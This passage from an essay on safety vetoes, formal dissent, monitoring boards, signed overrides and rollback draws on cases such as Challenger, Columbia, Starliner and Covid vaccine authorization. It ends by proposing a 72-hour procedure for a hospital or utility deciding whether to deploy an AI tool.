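Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could, because Boisjoly had no figures for the danger and someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Forty years later, Brian Russell, another of the engineers, still thought NASA had asked for the impossible, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*.

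The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. A veto is weak when its holder's income depends on the people who want to go ahead. The objection also never reached the NASA officials who approved the launch, because a project manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it further up.

Foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's left wing during launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. According to Spaceflight Now, the accident board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The chair of the mission management team cancelled one request after nobody confirmed a formal requirement for the pictures. NASA also failed to take up an offer from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, as Furniss reported for FlightGlobal. Columbia broke up on its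 return, and its crew of seven died. Pictures might not have saved them, although the board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue them if NASA had known early enough.

During the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, managers refused an inspection that could have shown the wing was unsafe, so they never had such a finding to overrule. A specialist with a veto therefore also needs the power to order a test.

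The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA first tried a model based on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, then settled on separate chains of command for project managers, engineers and safety staff. NASA pays its technical authorities from outside the project's budget (NASA, 2020). According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, their direction on technical requirements binds a project unless its managers escalate the dispute.

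Anyone at NASA can also raise a formal dissent:

1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management, which decides.
4. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

NASA requires a manager who rejects a dissent to explain why to the dissenter and to more senior managers, and it forbids retaliation. But it also expects dissenters to support their argument well, and a manager in a hurry could read that as a demand to prove that something will fail, which Boisjoly could not do before the Challenger launch.

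NASA's process faced a hard test in June 2024, when five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Four recovered, and the capsule docked. After about two months of tests, NASA decided to send Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

Accounts of how NASA reached that decision conflict. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe. NASA's own investigators, whose findings came out in February 2026, interviewed 66 people. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some of those people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About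 Starliner Failure*, quotes the finding that technical authorities felt ignored and that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the decision.

Both accounts may be accurate. The advisers watched senior reviews, while the investigators also asked engineers about the daily meetings, which improved later in the mission. If so, the formal route worked in the senior reviews after less formal pressure had nearly defeated it at lower levels. The astronauts also had another way home and could wait for it, so refusing had much milder consequences than it would in most emergencies.

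The capsule landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down. According to the investigators, one more failure in the same set would have killed any crew aboard.

Meetings without a published agenda added to the strain because people attended every one in case the decision was made there. The advisers also thought NASA should have declared a mishap or close call soon after docking, which would have made clear who was in charge of the decision. They now say technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). They doubt that NASA can maintain such oversight as it loses staff and faces uncertain budgets.

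### Criteria published before the decision

In September 2020, FDA staff wanted Covid-19 vaccine makers to follow at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose before seeking emergency authorization. Serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The requirement made authorization before the November 3 election very unlikely, and the White House held up the guidance.

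On October 6, FDA staff put the criteria in the briefing papers for a public meeting of outside vaccine advisers, so anyone who weakened them after that would have had to do so in public. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, though President Trump called it a "political hit job". The staff also had allies in nine vaccine makers, which had pledged in September not to seek authorization without adequate data.

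Waiting for the safety data the rule required delayed Pfizer's application by at most 11 days. The company announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked and applied for authorization on November 20. On December 11, news outlets reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA commissioner to authorize the vaccine that day or resign, an account the commissioner disputed. The FDA authorized it that evening, a day after its advisers had voted in favour. The safety data had already been collected by then, so pressure could hasten the decision but could not make the FDA decide without that data.

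Published criteria protect a decision only if someone sets them high enough before the results arrive. Two months of data from tens of thousands of volunteers could not reveal a harm as rare as the paralysis that followed the swine flu vaccine in 1976. A hospital in a hurry could also choose a pass mark it already knows the tool will meet.

### Outside monitoring boards

During a drug trial, a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians knows which patients are getting the drug, while the company and the treating doctors usually don't. The board compares the groups at planned intervals and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, is clearly working or has little chance of working.

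One such board acted quickly in the pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health began testing Eli Lilly's antibody drug bamlanivimab in hospital patients in August 2020. On October 13, the trial's board recommended a pause because of a possible safety problem. On October 26, it advised against giving the drug to more hospital patients because the drug was unlikely to help them. Two weeks later, the FDA authorized the drug for some patients outside hospital, but not for hospital patients.

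A board can also correct a company's claims. On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The board objected that the company might have used outdated data, and US health officials published the objection by the next morning. Two days later, the company revised the figure to 76%. The correction was small, but an outsider without access to the data could not have asked for it.

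Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. A board that checks the results five times, using the usual 5% significance threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of mistaking chance variation for a real difference. Boards therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

A monitoring board only advises, so the sponsor can ignore it. It also needs a comparison group. The FDA didn't require one for CLEWICU or COViage, so a board would have had little to examine. A hospital that introduces a triage tool on half its wards could ask three outsiders to compare those wards with the others every week.

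### Stop-work authority

Many oil, construction and manufacturing companies let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe without first having to convince anyone. Stopping usually causes little delay, because a supervisor can check the problem and restart the work within minutes.

Workers use this right far more in some places than in others. In one often-quoted comparison from the 2000s, workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord that signals a problem about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital system with about 5,000 employees, borrowed Toyota's method in 2002. Its staff raised about three safety alerts a month that year and 17 a month in 2005. Even 17 a month is low for an organisation of that size, so most staff evidently did not raise alerts for everyday doubts.

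The right to stop work can fail even when everyone has it, as on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. In a survey a few weeks before the explosion of April 2010, 46% of crew members said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. On the day of the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test and carried on, and 11 people died. Fear may not have been the main reason they didn't stop, since they hadn't recognised the danger.

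The right to stop using an AI tool suits tools whose performance staff can observe directly. A nurse can stop using a score that contradicts what she sees in her patient, but she can't know that it is failing in the same way on six other wards. Someone has to count these stoppages across the hospital, or each one will look like a local problem.

### Signed and disclosed overrides

If an official can override an objection without leaving a record, the next official may not know that anyone objected. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had restricted launches because of damage to the O-rings. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials responsible for launches did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

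Starliner had a similar gap. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not determine how officials came to waive a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew module, apparently without suitable test data. The thruster that failed during the uncrewed return was on that module.

When a British minister wants to spend public money in a way the responsible official can't defend, the official formally objects by asking for a written direction, and the minister who gives it takes responsibility. In May 2020, the head of the state-owned British Business Bank warned of very significant fraud and credit risks in a plan for emergency loans to small firms. Ministers gave the direction, and the scheme opened on May 4. It lent about £47 billion, and an early official estimate put fraud losses at £4.9 billion.

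The warning about fraud was correct, but ministers may still have been right to go ahead, because many firms would have run out of cash during longer checks. The procedure took days at most and made clear who had accepted the risk, but the public did not see the letters for months. Disclosure restrains an official most when it comes before the system is in wide use, while someone can still object.

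### Sunset clauses, staged release and rollback

A sunset clause ends a permission unless someone renews it, but renewal can become routine. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Sunset clauses worked better in Britain's Coronavirus Act, where most of the remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2022. The difference may be that the threat of terrorism had no obvious end.

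An end date for an emergency measure works better alongside a condition that ends the measure automatically. By the end of 2021, the FDA had received more than 18,000 reports of problems with Covid-19 tests, according to GAO, but no number of reports would have automatically ended the agency's tolerance of unreviewed tests. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that governments define in advance the conditions that activate emergency powers over AI. At the same time, governments could define the conditions that end those powers.

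Staged release limits the damage before a trigger is reached, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, but it relies on someone being able to reverse the change, and a rollback can also go wrong. When faulty code set off runaway trading at Knight Capital in 2012, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the fault on those servers too. A rehearsal on a copy of the system might have revealed this in minutes.

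### Can a veto kill?

The main objection to a veto is that people can die while it is in force. In late February 2020, researchers in Seattle had a working coronavirus test but no permission to use it on patients. They tested samples from a flu study anyway and found an infected teenager, one of the first signs that the virus was spreading locally. Within days, regulators told them to stop because the laboratory lacked certification for clinical work. Chatham House credits the fast response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to emergency powers that bypassed the usual veto points.

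In the earlier triage example, a tool has a 40% chance of saving 20 lives a week and a 60% chance of causing 10 deaths a week. The example shows which kinds of veto this objection defeats. Suppose a specialist opposes deploying the tool on the first day of the 20-week crisis.

| What happens to the objection | Average lives saved |
|---|---|
| Officials ignore it and never check the tool | 40 |
| An absolute veto keeps the tool out for the whole crisis | 0 |
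| A four-week veto delays the tool, but nobody tests it | 32 |
| A four-week veto delays the tool while staff test it | 128 |
| An official overrides it, and staff always withdraw a bad tool after four weeks | 136 |
| An official overrides it, and staff withdraw a bad tool only half the time | 88 |

The objection holds for a veto that nobody ever lifts, which does worse here than no veto, but not for a short veto if someone uses the time for a test. Compared with testing first, an override saves at most eight more lives and loses 40 if withdrawal fails half the time, so an official should override only when staff have shown that they can switch the tool off.

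An absolute veto makes more sense when a failure would be catastrophic. If a bad tool caused 1,000 deaths a week instead of 10, deploying it immediately could be better than testing it first only if it had more than a 98% chance of working. Nobody should be able to override the veto on a system that controls weapons, or on a model that can't be recalled after release, until the tests are complete.

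For most tools, a veto that a named official can override is the better choice. The official can act when the specialist is too cautious, but is accountable for that decision. Overrides can become routine, as NASA's O-ring waivers did. An organisation can watch for this by counting its overrides and reporting the total to its board.

If the ministry waits 72 hours and then starts with monitoring, the delay leads to 0.4 × 20 × 3/7 ≈ 3.4 more deaths on average. Using those hours to prepare for withdrawal saves about five lives if it cuts the chance that a bad tool stays in use from 10% to 5%.

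### A 72-hour procedure

The procedure below combines the arrangements for a hypothetical hospital or utility that has 72 hours to decide whether to use an AI tool. Its last column separates evidence from judgment. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Hours | Who does what | Who can say no | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The chief executive names a technical lead from outside the project and announces when the decision will be made. The head of the ward or plant writes down what the tool will do and how staff will work without it. | The technical lead, if the use is unclear | Evidence that a tool can suit one task and not another. Judgment on the roles. |
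| 6–12 | The technical lead sets the pass mark and the withdrawal triggers, and sends them to everyone involved before any results arrive. | The technical lead, if the supplier won't allow a test | Evidence from the FDA's vaccine criteria, a single case. Judgment on the numbers. |
| 12–36 | The organisation's own analysts test the tool on recent local records, or on a copy of the network that includes its oldest critical machines. | The technical lead, if the tool misses the pass mark | Strong evidence that tools can fail in new places. |
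| 36–60 | The tool runs on live data without anyone acting on its output. Staff rehearse switching it off and doing the work by hand. | Anyone who sees the rehearsal fail | Evidence from silent trials, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. Judgment on the length. |
| 60–68 | Two outside reviewers read the results. The chief executive asks each specialist separately for a written view, including the chance that the tool will work. | The reviewers can only advise | Evidence that people stay silent in meetings. Judgment that written answers help. |
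| 68–72 | The chief executive refuses the tool, extends the hold or starts with one ward or site. | The technical lead, unless the chief executive signs an override with reasons | Mostly judgment. |

The chief executive can't override a hold caused by a failed rehearsal. That hold continues until staff show they can switch the tool off, which may take only a few more hours. The chief executive sends any other override, along with the technical lead's objection, to the board and the regulator before the tool goes live.

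The test on past records comes first because it is quick and can rule out a bad tool. If the records include 50 patients who deteriorated and the tool detects 80% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the tool from one that detects half, but not from one that detects 75%. The silent run is meant to catch failures like that of the kidney model, which marked every image as blocked because of a file format. It is too short to measure accuracy.

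The withdrawal trigger also has to work with small numbers of cases. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and staff will switch the tool off if it misses at least five of the first 10 patients who deteriorate. A tool that really detects 80% would trip this rule about 3% of the time, while one that detects only 40%, roughly the Epic score's rate at Michigan's high-risk cut-off, would trip it about 83% of the time. A utility can't wait for 10 failures, so its trigger might be a single unplanned pump shutdown or one operator locked out of the control system.

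Much of this is possible in 72 hours only if the organisation has chosen the reviewers, arranged their access to data and rehearsed the manual routine before the crisis. It also needs to know in advance whom to call. During the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough, according to Chatham House.

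If an attack is already under way, a utility may have less than 72 hours. It could isolate the affected machines under rules it has rehearsed, and limit the new AI tool to giving advice that a person checks. If it has to shorten the procedure, it should keep the switch-off rehearsal and cut the outside review, because the reviewers can still report after the tool has started on one site.

Once the tool is in use, any member of staff can stop using it at their own station, and the technical lead counts these stops every day. The lead can switch the tool off everywhere as soon as a trigger is met, without asking the chief executive. If the tool passes a review after seven days, it goes to half of the remaining wards or sites, chosen at random so the reviewers have a comparison group. The permission ends on day 28 unless the chief executive signs a new one with the results attached.
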